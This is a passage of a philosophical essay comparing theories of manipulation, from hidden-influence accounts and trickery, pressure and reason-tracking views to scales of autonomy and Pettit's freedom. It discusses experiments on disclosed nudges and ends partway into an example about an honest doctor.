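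In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk (2022) adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

Susser and colleagues answer the examples of Satan, the guilt trip and the rival by comparing them with the friends who parade martinis in front of Clara. If Clara really cannot resist, her friends have coerced her with an irresistible incentive. If she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason, such as the thought that people should always have something they love when it is in front of them. In both cases she knows what her friends are doing and remains the author of her decision. Zardiashvili applies the same argument to Satan and Christ.

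The companion article adds that people who seem to tempt or guilt-trip others openly have usually tried and failed to hide what they are doing. This may explain some cases of nagging parents and sulking friends, but it can't explain Gorin's case, because the rival never tries to hide anything.

Clara either can or cannot resist the martinis, so in one sense the argument covers every possibility. But it doesn't follow that her friends have coerced her if she can't resist, or persuaded her if she can.

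Suppose Gorin's recovering alcoholic cannot resist the drink. Susser and colleagues define coercion as restricting people's acceptable options, but she still has an excellent option, which is to refuse. Because she is unable to take that option, her situation is more like being hypnotized than being threatened with a gun.

Her case is also hard to classify in the quadrant. Its "no choice" category includes people who have acceptable alternatives but cannot choose between them. If her rival's descriptions of drunkenness overwhelm her, he has changed her perception and left her without a choice, so by the quadrant's two questions his influence is manipulation. But the definition of manipulation excludes it, because he has hidden nothing. Zardiashvili says that if the target knows an influence is likely to exploit their vulnerability, and nothing else essential is hidden, it can be classified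 as coercive. But coercion in the quadrant is supposed to change the target's options, which the rival's descriptions don't do.

Now suppose she could have resisted. Persuasion in the narrow sense changes people's minds with reasons they can examine. She might examine the reasons for drinking, decide they are terrible, and drink anyway. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, or weakness of will. Susser and colleagues think weakness of will supports their view, because someone who knowingly struggles with a temptation surely makes the final choice. That seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone persuaded her, because she made the choice without changing her mind.

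This leaves room for a kind of open influence that is neither coercion nor persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argued in 2025 that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment (akratically). The entry leaves open whether pressure generally works this way, but even one such case would show that the martini argument is incomplete.

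Some of the other examples are easier for defenders of hiddenness to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone without concealing why. The teenager has made more nagging the consequence of refusing, so this could count as an incentive in the quadrant. In Janice's case, if her parents really will be sick with fear, Mike has told her something true and relevant. If he is exaggerating, he is hiding that from her, and this can count as manipulation under the hidden-influence theory.

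Klenk also objects that whether someone manipulates should depend on what that person does, not on how perceptive the target is. If a car salesman asks a buyer to imagine what his colleagues would think if they saw him in a more expensive car, and the buyer sees through this appeal to his pride, the hidden-influence theory implies that the salesman has not manipulated him. Klenk also worries that the theory puts some of the blame on people who fail to notice manipulation, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

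The comparison with deception is a good reply to this. A lie deceives only people who don't see through it, but it doesn't follow that victims of fraud are to blame, or that governments should teach people to spot fraud instead of banning it. Similarly, the salesman's practice is manipulative whether or not it works, and a law could prohibit it. Klenk considers defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, which would avoid his objection, but says that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject that definition. Their position is less clear than he suggests. The companion article calls attempted covertness "central to manipulation", but also says that, strictly speaking, manipulators succeed only when the target is unaware of them.

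### What has to be hidden

People who agree that manipulation must be hidden can still disagree about what the manipulator has to hide. Cass Sunstein gives the example of the graphic health warnings that governments require on cigarette packets. Smokers can see the pictures, but few know which psychological mechanisms make them effective. Sunstein asks whether the government manipulates smokers unless it also explains these mechanisms. He thinks this problem is serious enough to give up hiddenness as the defining feature, and instead defines manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection.

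Susser and colleagues reply that people never know everything about what influences them and don't need to, because they get by on reliable assumptions. An ordinary smoker can guess that health officials want people to stop smoking, and that the pictures work partly through fear and disgust. But suppose the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that people would give up smoking and take up drinking. The pictures would be the same, but smokers would be wrong about why they were there. Susser and colleagues say the influence would then be hidden in the relevant sense.

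This suggests a test: an influence fails if the truth about it would overturn an assumption that people were relying on. The teacher's invented attendance policy fails because students normally assume that the rules their teachers announce are real.

Other cases are less clear. Minnesota tried to encourage people to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% of Minnesotans already did. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden. But most people can guess that a message about tax from the state is meant to get them to pay. The companion article reaches a similar verdict about cafeterias that put healthy food at eye level. Customers who know that shops arrange their shelves to increase sales might expect cafeterias to arrange food to influence their choices too. People's assumptions vary with their experience,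 so the same display could manipulate some customers and not others.

Susser and colleagues could answer that the test depends on what people are entitled to assume. They do say that people ought to be able to assume that nobody is secretly meddling in their decisions. But this would make the test partly moral, because deciding which assumptions people are entitled to make requires a value judgment. They criticise Sunstein for also needing a value judgment, in his case to decide how much reflection is "sufficient".

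Another proposal is that manipulators must hide their intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that they obscure their intentions enough to be able to deny them. These proposals fit Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* well, since he pretends to be the friend of the man he is destroying, but they fit less well when teenagers pressure a friend to smoke and everyone knows what they want.

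### Experiments on disclosed nudges

Many public toilets in the Netherlands have a picture of a fly in the urinal. Zardiashvili counts it as a hidden influence because men aim at it without thinking, which reduces spills. But a man who learns why the fly is there may well go on aiming at it, in which case its effect doesn't depend on his not knowing.

The philosopher Luc Bovens suspected that nudges are often different, and wrote in 2009 that they "work best in the dark". Researchers have tested this mainly with defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. In a typical experiment, one group sees only the default, while another also sees a message explaining that the default may influence them or what it is meant to achieve.

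In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which states what medical care someone would want if they became too ill to say. They told some participants about the default before they filled in the form and others afterwards, when they could still change their answers. The default influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

Mary Steffel and colleagues reported in 2016 that people thought defaults were more ethical with a disclosure, but that disclosure didn't make them less effective. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found similar results in a 2018 laboratory experiment in which participants could give money towards reducing carbon emissions. A default amount increased contributions, and telling participants about its possible influence, its purpose, or both made no significant difference.

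The experiments by Steffel's and Bruns's teams were fairly small, with 104 to 333 people in each main comparison. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) later combined results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. It examined people's choices separately from their thoughts or feelings about the nudge.

In the 55 comparisons that measured choices, disclosed nudges did slightly better than undisclosed ones, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If the results followed a normal distribution, this would put the average person who saw the disclosure at about the 55th percentile of those who didn't. Disclosure had no significant effect on people's attitudes or intentions.

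The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that disclosure makes nudges more effective. Smaller studies tended to report larger benefits, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Two statistical corrections for this reduced the estimate to -0.09 and -0.04, neither significantly different from zero, but a third raised it to 0.40. When Bruns and colleagues used only studies that also had a group without any nudge, they found no significant difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges. Several of the messages also asked participants to help the researchers, which gave people an extra reason to go along with the nudge. The evidence does support the claim that disclosing a default usually does little to weaken it.

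It is much less clear whether this is true of other influences. Of the 117 results that Bruns and colleagues analysed, 103 concerned defaults. Only two results came from field experiments, both about food, and these showed almost no difference (0.02). For nudges that changed the information people received, the average was -0.06, with a confidence interval from -0.19 to 0.06. We can therefore conclude little from these experiments about inflated opening prices and nothing about guilt trips.

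Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, also concluded that nudges generally remain effective when people have a good chance to detect and understand them, but warned that problems with the studies limit what anyone can infer from them. The Center for Social Norms and Behavioral Dynamics at the University of Pennsylvania compared different kinds of disclosure. Across 87 tests, disclosure helped in 38% and made no difference in 60%. Only explaining how the nudge worked seemed to make nudges significantly more effective. Sunstein had asked whether a government must explain the mechanisms behind its warnings. Whether or not it must, the Center's result suggests that it could often explain how a nudge works without making it less effective.

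Defaults may still influence people who have been told about them because disclosure doesn't remove the reasons for keeping a default. Some people treat the default as a recommendation, and others keep it because changing it takes effort.

### If an influence still works once disclosed

These results don't refute the hidden-influence theory. Susser and colleagues claim that hidden influences undermine people's authorship of their decisions, not that influences stop working when people find out about them. Someone who reads that a default may influence her might think it over and keep the default because she agrees with it. In that case, the disclosure has helped her author her own decision, which is what the theory requires.

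But she might read the message and still keep the default out of habit. Susser and colleagues say that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they routinely factor that into their decisions. The experiments give some reason to doubt that this happens automatically, since people often choose much as they would have without the message. Their choices alone don't show whether they considered the influence, ignored it, or tried to resist it and failed. If they ignored it or failed to resist, it is hard to see how the disclosure restored their authorship. Yet on the quadrant, disclosing everything essential about the default would turn it from manipulation into persuasion with reasons, even if the message gave nobody a reason to choose the default.

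One way to avoid this result is to ask whether the influence depends on being hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alan Strudler, who described manipulation in 2005 as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The teacher's invented attendance policy fits this description, because students who know it is invented have no reason to obey it. If manipulation had to fit Strudler's description, a default that works equally well with a message attached would not be manipulation even without the message. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, it could be manipulation until the message appeared.

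The difference matters when regulators try to protect people through disclosure. Once a gym has to admit that its joining fee is fictional, the salesman's offer no longer works. But requiring a website to admit that it chose a default for its own benefit may end the manipulation, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, even though most visitors still accept the default.

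## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or indifference to reasons

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation. Most rival accounts imply that it is, but for different reasons, so a single guilt trip is a good way to compare them. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, an early draft of Barnhill's theory, Janice books a trip to Brazil instead of New York. Mike's real objection in this version is the cost, but he talks about how frightened her parents will be. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could therefore say that he is concealing his motive.

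To rule out that reply, suppose that Mike really is frightened and Janice knows it. He tells her that he is trying to make her feel guilty, and admits that his nerves are a poor reason for her to give up a holiday. But all weekend he keeps saying that he won't sleep while she is away. He doesn't threaten to do anything if she goes, and she could still catch her flight. By Sunday evening she feels so guilty that she cancels.

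In the quadrant, Mike telling Janice that he would lose sleep over the trip counts as persuasion with reasons. He would have lost sleep whether or not he mentioned it, so he has changed only how she sees her options. She can still go, and he has hidden nothing. But the label is odd, because he doesn't think he has given her a good reason to stay.

### Trickery and faulty states of mind

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) asks what several varied cases have in common. A swindler poses as a police officer to get someone's savings. Iago makes Othello jealous with misleading evidence. A man sulks until his friend gives in. Students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

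Noggle argues that manipulators all try to lead their targets astray. He compares influencing someone to adjusting three levers, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. People act manipulatively when they try to move someone else's levers away from these settings. Philosophers call this a trickery account because it extends the idea of deception from false beliefs to other faulty states of mind.

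The account can cover open influence. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel chose last time, but he sulks to get his way again. He wants Gretel's sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should. He isn't trying to give her a false belief, since she already knows what he would like. Mike does the same with Janice's guilt, so he acts manipulatively too.

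Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own ideals. If Mike sincerely believed that a good daughter never frightens her parents, he would be trying to make Janice feel what he considered the right amount of guilt. Noggle wouldn't call this manipulative, even if Mike ought to know better, just as someone who says something false isn't lying if they believe it. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, manipulation depends on whether the state of mind really is faulty, so a sincere Mike could still manipulate Janice.

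Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. In one of her fictional examples, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that making decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush invades Iraq. Rove knows that this is a bad reason to start a war, so he has made Bush more self-interested than he thinks Bush should be. Barnhill still regards this as advice, not manipulation.

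She therefore adds the condition that a manipulator makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or are unlikely to be in the present situation. The word "typically" allows her to count a nurse as manipulative if he flirts with a stubborn patient until the patient takes his heart medicine. The medicine is good for the patient, but giving in to flirtation usually isn't a good way to make decisions. Mike also manipulates Janice on this account, because excessive guilt tends to make people neglect their own interests.

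In the draft, Barnhill keeps the manipulator's ideals as one test and adds the target's interests as a second. Her published 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, refers to "ideals" without specifying whose. She suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

Barnhill also excludes plain lies, though she admits that this may seem ad hoc. Cohen gives an example that supports her. A passer-by asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks the man deceives the passer-by without manipulating him, because he pays no attention to how the passer-by thinks and has no plan for him. If Cohen is right, Zardiashvili is wrong to treat all deception as manipulation. The teacher's invented attendance policy could still be manipulation, since it was part of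 a plan to fill the classroom.

Cohen also argues that manipulators needn't lead anyone astray. In one example, a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. The father believes in giving, his children are watching, and the contrast between the chocolates and the beggar's need is real. He gives, and by his own standards he is right to. Cohen calls this manipulation, but Noggle could plausibly reply that the beggar only waited for a good moment to present a good reason.

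### Pressure that falls short of coercion

Threatening to end a friendship is a form of emotional blackmail that can work without trickery, since the threat may be sincere and the target may fully understand it. Some philosophers therefore describe this sort of manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argued in 1992 that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince people that an action makes sense by their own standards, and instead tries to get their agreement by pressing on what the influencer takes to be the "manipulable features" of their motivation. A coercer, by contrast, uses incentives so strong that no rational person could be expected to resist them. Marcia Baron similarly describes some manipulation as "pressure to acquiesce", backed by a threat that differs from a coercive one mainly because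 it is easier to resist.

This fits Mike well, even though Janice knows what he is doing. He has given up on convincing her that she should stay and is trying to make her feel guilty instead.

Many manipulators apply no pressure. Someone might, for example, mention one option first, knowing that people often choose it for that reason. This isn't an objection to most of these philosophers, who say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Allen Wood, for example, discusses pressure but describes manipulation more broadly, as influence that circumvents or subverts people's rational decision-making.

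Cohen's objection to the pressure account is more serious. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another version, a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the million harder to refuse, yet the gang member coerces you, while the rich man, Cohen thinks, only manipulates you. So the amount of pressure can't be what separates manipulation from coercion.

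A defender could reply that the rich man exerts no pressure, because you can refuse him and be no worse off. This is reasonable, but it changes the account, because the difference between the two men would then depend on what happens to people who refuse rather than on how hard it is to refuse.

### One kind of manipulation or two

If some manipulators use trickery and others use pressure, we could define manipulation as the use of either. Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper does roughly this, defining it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. In his example, which Barnhill retells, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife begins to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, and she cheerfully admits it.

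A definition of this kind covers many cases but doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is a mixture of coercion and deception. But some manipulators use only one, such as teenagers who pressure a friend to smoke without misleading him.

In 2020, Noggle proposed that manipulators who use trickery and those who use pressure both get people to make a mistake. As Cohen explains the theory, an incentive can be large enough to make an action the best choice, so someone who responds to it makes no mistake. Manipulative pressure is weaker, and succeeds only if people give in when they would do better to resist. Noggle thinks they do so akratically, against their own better judgment. With trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Noggle developed this Mistake Account in a 2025 book.

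On this account, whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on how she reasons. If she thinks she should go to Brazil but cancels because she can't bear another hour of guilt, she has acted against her better judgment, and Mike has manipulated her. But if she decides calmly that one holiday isn't worth two weeks of her father's misery, it is hard to see what mistake she has made. Mike would then have tried to manipulate her and failed, although he got what he wanted.

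Cohen uses one of Barnhill's examples to argue that pressure can succeed without the target making a mistake. A couple are discussing a family camping trip that only one of them wants. That parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the other parent decides that going is better than disappointing them. Many people would call this manipulation, even though the reluctant parent's decision is reasonable.

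In 1996, Noggle set aside cases in which someone changes the target's circumstances. He compared them to herding cattle, and manipulation to riding a horse. Barnhill also sets the camping trip aside, as manipulation of a *situation* rather than a person. Cohen replies that this restriction is out of date. Philosophers now spend much of their time on nudges, which change people's surroundings, and Noggle himself has applied his theory to them.

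Another of Cohen's examples involves pressure rather than a change to someone's surroundings. You are dithering over an option that you will obviously take in the end, and it may soon be too late. A friend hurries and pesters you until you shout that you'll take it. You have chosen what you think best, so you haven't acted akratically. Noggle could call your panic a faulty emotion. But if the option really was about to disappear, some urgency was appropriate, and the friend may have made your emotions fit the situation better.

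Noggle's claim about akrasia seems right about many guilt trips, but less so about those in which people give in for sensible reasons.

### Good reasons and careless influence

Moti Gorin argues that manipulators can use good reasons. In his example, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James will inherit money if Jacques dies. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has not interfered with Jacques's reasoning.

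Gorin concludes that what makes an influence manipulative is that it deliberately fails to "track reasons". On his definition, which Cohen quotes, a manipulator deliberately and non-coercively leads someone to do something, and at least one of the following is true:

1. The manipulator thinks the target lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. The manipulator thinks the target has sufficient reason, but isn't motivated by that reason.
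3. The target's reason does motivate the manipulator, who nevertheless deliberately gets the target to act on a different one.
4. The manipulator uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music.

James meets the first or second condition, depending on whether he thinks Jacques has sufficient reason to die. But the example doesn't refute the hidden-influence theory, because James presumably doesn't reveal why he has taken up theology. If he had begun by mentioning the inheritance, some people would still call him a manipulator, while others would say he had persuaded his cousin for a terrible purpose.

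Mike meets the first condition because he admits that Janice has no good reason to cancel. Gorin's definition would be harder for him to avoid than Noggle's. If he sincerely thought that Brazil was too dangerous and that Janice ought to feel guilty about worrying him, he wouldn't be manipulating her on Noggle's 1996 account. But he would still meet Gorin's third condition if he wanted her to stay because of the danger and deliberately got her to act on guilt instead.

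Cohen objects that Gorin's conditions count too much as manipulation. A friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons, but it isn't manipulation. Ordinary advice from someone with a motive of their own isn't manipulation either. Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully says that she would make useful contacts there. He says this because he hopes she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation in this, because David has given a good answer to her question. Cohen thinks David would have manipulated Dina if he had approached her himself, knowing that she was attracted to him.

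Both versions fit Gorin's second condition, since Dina's contacts don't motivate David. Gorin could insist that David manipulates Dina a little in both, but then much ordinary advice would be manipulation. Cohen thinks the problem is that we need some sense of what manipulation is before we can tell which of someone's motives matter.

Baron has also suggested looking at the manipulator's character. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how far, when and for what purposes people try to influence others. The opposite vice is influencing others too little, for example by letting a drunk friend drive home. Mike's weekend of complaints looks excessive, but a single remark about his worries wouldn't. However, Baron's vice is broader than manipulation, because people who coerce others also influence them too much, as do those who keep giving good arguments after being asked to stop.

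Klenk's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is more specific: manipulators want people to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals reasons for it. Suppose a charity tests two photographs and keeps the one that raises more money, without asking which gives donors a better idea of its work. This isn't manipulative on Noggle's 1996 account, because nobody at the charity is trying to mislead donors, but it is on Klenk's, even if the chosen photograph happens to be the more informative one.

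For Klenk, whether Mike is manipulating Janice depends on why he keeps talking about his sleepless nights. If he does it because he knows that guilt works on her, he is manipulating her, even if his fear is a good reason. He isn't manipulating her if he wants her to take his fear into account because he thinks it matters.

This theory may also count too much as manipulation. People who smile at a clerk rarely consider whether the smile gives the clerk a reason to help them. It also seems odd to call Iago careless, since he makes sure that Othello gets bad reasons. Klenk could answer that Iago disregards good reasons because he chooses his methods by whether they work. But the smile would still count as manipulation, since people also choose it because it works.

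### Sunstein's "sufficiently"

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. If Mike tells Janice once that he will worry, she can think about it and decide. By the twentieth time, he is telling her nothing new and may just be wearing her down.

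Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum objected that deciding how much reflection is sufficient requires a value judgment. Cohen thinks the standard comes from prevailing norms, which vary with the relationship and the situation. For example, the same remark might count as ordinary grumbling in one family and emotional blackmail in another. Cohen thinks these norms are too complicated for any definition to capture.

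Sunstein replies that the word leaves some openness "and properly so". Vague standards can be useful, as when courts decide whether people took "reasonable" care, which they have long done. But two officials could accept his definition and still disagree about Mike, because they disagree about how fathers should treat their adult daughters. The definition therefore doesn't fully separate what manipulation is from what is acceptable.

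In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein argues that we can define manipulation before judging it, but adds that his preferred definitions contain something like an explanation of why it is presumptively wrong. One of his opening test cases is a guilt trip. A father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California points out that he raised the child for years and may not live much longer. Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover all manipulation, and offers two quite different accounts. He also proposes a legal right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is enough for this purpose if it picks out the practices that governments should regulate.

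### Cohen's machine metaphor

Cohen doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. Felicia Ackerman made a similar suggestion in 1995. Barnhill found that suggestion tempting and joked that she would fall back on it once her audience had raised seventeen counterexamples to her own definition.

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that rational persuasion is usually so mixed with other kinds of influence that we can't identify manipulation by separating them. He argues that people instead see an influence as manipulation when it strikes them as similar to operating a machine, which he calls "mechanification". Noggle's image of levers is similar, but Noggle uses it to introduce a definition, whereas Cohen thinks the metaphor is part of the concept.

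The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make people see an influence this way:

- The influencer intends to work the target like a mechanism.
- The influence gets into the target's head.
- It exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects the target doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

Cohen's theory requires no particular combination of features, and most of them come in degrees. Mike gets into Janice's head, exploits her tender conscience and causes her to lose a holiday, but he is completely transparent. If her family has always argued like this, his behaviour is also expected. It is therefore some way from the clearest cases of manipulation, and the theory has no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence.

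This explains disagreements about guilt trips better than a strict definition does. It is less helpful for settling them, because two people can agree on every feature of Mike's behaviour and still see it differently. Cohen accepts that some of these disagreements are legitimate, but a regulator would still have to decide where manipulation begins, and the theory doesn't provide a threshold.

Noggle and Cohen have also written about each other's theories. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies introduce four articles by the two philosophers for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. Comments by four other authors are planned for March 2027.

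### Placing the rival accounts on the quadrant

Zardiashvili's manipulation occupies one box. The rival accounts would spread it more widely:

| Account | Where manipulation could fall on the quadrant |
|---|---|
| Noggle in 1996 | Both perception boxes, since Iago hides his influence and Hansel doesn't |
| Barnhill | Both perception boxes, but without plain lies |
| Kligman and Culver; Baron on pressure | Partly in persuasion with incentives, where a threat to end a friendship adds a bearable cost |
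| Noggle's Mistake Account | Both perception boxes, and incentives that people accept against their better judgment |
| Gorin | Any box except coercion |
| Klenk | No fixed box, because neither axis concerns whether the agent cares about reasons |
| Sunstein | Mainly the perception boxes, as a matter of degree |
| Cohen | Off the grid, because manipulation has no sharp boundary and can change options or perception |

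To count Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, Zardiashvili would have to drop both the requirement that something essential be hidden and the requirement that the target have no choice, since Janice could have caught her flight. All of these accounts allow that people can be manipulated while remaining free to refuse.

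## Whether a manipulated person has lost a choice

On the quadrant's effect axis, a target either has a choice or has none, so students who believe in a false attendance policy are in the same column as a student at gunpoint. Writers on medical ethics have generally used a scale instead. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) asked when a patient's consent is the patient's own decision and when somebody else controls it. They put coercion at one end, because it controls people completely, and persuasion at the other, because it doesn't control them at all. Manipulation lies between the two, ranging from almost as controlling as coercion to so easy to resist that the decision remains the patient's own.

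### Three kinds of manipulation

Faden and Beauchamp divide manipulation into three kinds. Someone who manipulates options changes what the target can do, for example by offering an incentive or making a threat that the target can resist. Someone who manipulates information lies, withholds facts or slants them. Psychological manipulation covers other ways of influencing a person's mind, such as flattery, inducing guilt and subliminal suggestion.

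On the quadrant, most manipulation of options would be persuasion with incentives. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, also thinks that Faden and Beauchamp use the word "manipulation" too broadly. On their account, a professor who offers students extra credit for attending a lecture is manipulating them, and so is someone who flatters a partner to cheer them up after a hard day. Few people would call either one manipulation. The professor's offer is almost the same as that of Zardiashvili's teacher, who promises chocolate cake.

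Blumenthal-Barby would drop the word "manipulation", partly because it sounds like an accusation. She calls most of the range between rational persuasion and coercion "nonargumentative influence" and divides it in two. Reason-bypassing influence, such as defaults and subconscious cues, doesn't engage people's reasoning, and they are often unaware of it. Reason-countering influence works against their reasoning through emotion, desire or social pressure, and people often know that it is happening.

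The same tactic can work with or without a person noticing its influence. If a driver hears that 86% of people wear seat belts and puts hers on without noticing the connection, the influence has bypassed her reasoning. But if a boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers, an employee may feel pressure to get vaccinated and know exactly where it comes from.

The employee can ask herself how much she minds her boss's disapproval, and then refuse. The driver can't resist in this way because she doesn't know there is anything to resist. Blumenthal-Barby therefore thinks resistibility is the wrong test for many cases that worry people. For example, when a doctor conceals a treatment from a patient, people's objection isn't that the concealment was too strong for the patient to resist.

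Faden and Beauchamp also consider how far an influence interferes with the target's understanding. Blumenthal-Barby replies that people can govern themselves while misunderstanding a great deal. She borrows an example from the philosopher James Stacey Taylor about the English explorer Martin Frobisher, who sailed to collect gold and brought back fool's gold. He misunderstood what he was collecting, but the voyages were still his own decision.

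The example shows that people can act autonomously without fully understanding what they are doing. It counts less against a test based on whether *someone else* has interfered with their understanding. If a rival had planted the fool's gold to lure Frobisher away from England, it would be much harder to call the voyages entirely his own.

### The case for a scale

A scale makes it easier to describe partial losses of choice. Suppose Priya is choosing between four hotels, any of which would suit her. Her travel agent earns a bonus on the Grand, and he knows she likes the Harbour best and the Grand second. He falsely tells her the Harbour is full, and she books the Grand. He has hidden something essential and the lie has worked, so by Zardiashvili's definition he has manipulated her. But the other two hotels are as she believes them to be, and she could have booked either. It seems more accurate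 to say she had less choice than to say she had none.

Zardiashvili accepts that people keep some agency even under hypnosis, but also states that there are "no degrees in manipulation". These claims are compatible, because whether someone was manipulated is a separate question from how much agency they lost. Zardiashvili even proposes a way to measure how manipulative a practice is. The effect axis could therefore have degrees without changing the definition of manipulation.

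Judgments about blame also seem to come in degrees. Kiener notes that coercion normally removes or at least reduces a person's blame. Susser and colleagues observe that people tend to think coercion almost always excuses what someone does, while manipulation only sometimes does, because they believe manipulators usually have less control. In an experiment, Murray and Lombrozo found that people hold someone less responsible for an act if another person manipulated them into it. This result fits the idea of a scale, but it doesn't by itself show that manipulation excuses people less than coercion does.

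One argument for keeping a yes-or-no column is that officials and doctors often need a yes-or-no answer. A surgeon has to either operate or not, even when the patient's consent was only partly valid. Faden and Beauchamp ask whether an action is *substantially* autonomous, which sets a threshold on the scale. This gives the surgeon an answer and makes clear that somebody had to decide where to set the threshold.

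It is hard to rank a subliminal message against a strict attendance rule on a single scale. Two scales would work better, one for how hard it is to refuse and one for how much the influence distorts the target's understanding. A threat at gunpoint makes refusing very hard without distorting anything, while a good lie can distort a great deal without putting the target under any pressure. These scales roughly match the two meanings of "no choice" in Zardiashvili's definition: the target has no acceptable alternatives, or is unable to choose between the alternatives.

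### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting an option

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom offers the quadrant's column some support. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he holds that people can hinder someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. Ruth, the landlord who wants her tenant Daniel to leave, could use all three methods. If she changes the locks, she removes the option of staying. If she threatens to throw his furniture into the street, she replaces that option with a worse one, staying and losing his furniture. If she forges a letter condemning the building, Daniel can still stay, but he has a false idea of what staying would involve.

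The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people lose freedom only when something prevents them from doing what they want. Pettit replies that changing people's options, or getting them to misunderstand those options, also makes their choice less free. Pettit also holds that a hindrance reduces freedom whether or not it is morally justified, which fits Zard's non-moral definitions.

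Pettit's account also covers incentives. When Ruth offers Daniel cash to leave, he can turn it down, so Pettit would say that she has added an option without replacing any. But a reward that Daniel was unable to reject would reduce his freedom in the same way as a penalty.

Some philosophers still side with Hobbes. Pettit explains that, in their view, replacing or misrepresenting an option may reduce a person's *overall* freedom, because the person can't both take the option and escape what someone has done to it. This explains the threat well, since Daniel can't both stay and keep his furniture, but it is less convincing for the forged letter. The letter prevents Daniel only from staying without having been deceived, which seems a roundabout way to explain what Ruth has done to him.

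If Pettit is right, a manipulator who lies about someone's options interferes with the same thing a coercer does, which is a good reason to put manipulation and coercion near each other. But Pettit says only that misrepresenting an option reduces freedom, not that it leaves a person without an acceptable alternative. Suppose Priya's travel agent had actually filled the Harbour by booking its last room for another client. Priya would still have had acceptable alternatives to the Grand, so she would have kept her choice as the quadrant defines it. It is hard to see why a false report that the Harbour is full would take that choice away if a true one would not.

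A defender of the column could argue, as Zard does, that the lie, unlike filling the hotel, prevents Priya from taking her agent's dishonesty into account. This is a real loss, but it affects her judgment of one hotel out of four and is again a matter of degree.

Pettit's argument also doesn't cover every case classed as manipulation. In Zardiashvili's example, a teacher invites a colleague for coffee in the sunshine, hoping that the colleague will miss a writing goal. The coffee and the sunshine are what they appear to be, and the teacher has misrepresented only a motive. To count this as a loss of choice, Zardiashvili needs the further claim that people choose less freely when they don't know why someone is influencing them.

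In another respect, Pettit's argument covers more than manipulation. He thinks that hindering any of a person's options reduces their freedom, including options they don't want. Otherwise, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. So believing in the gym's fictional joining fee reduces Nadia's freedom even if she had already decided to sign up that day. Zard would say the salesman hadn't manipulated her, because his offer made no difference to what she did.

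### A doctor who tells the truth

Honest bad news raises a different problem for the column. Suppose Omar is seriously ill and believes he can choose between surgery, tablets and waiting. His doctor wants him to have the surgery, hides nothing from him, and truthfully tells him that nothing else will save his life.

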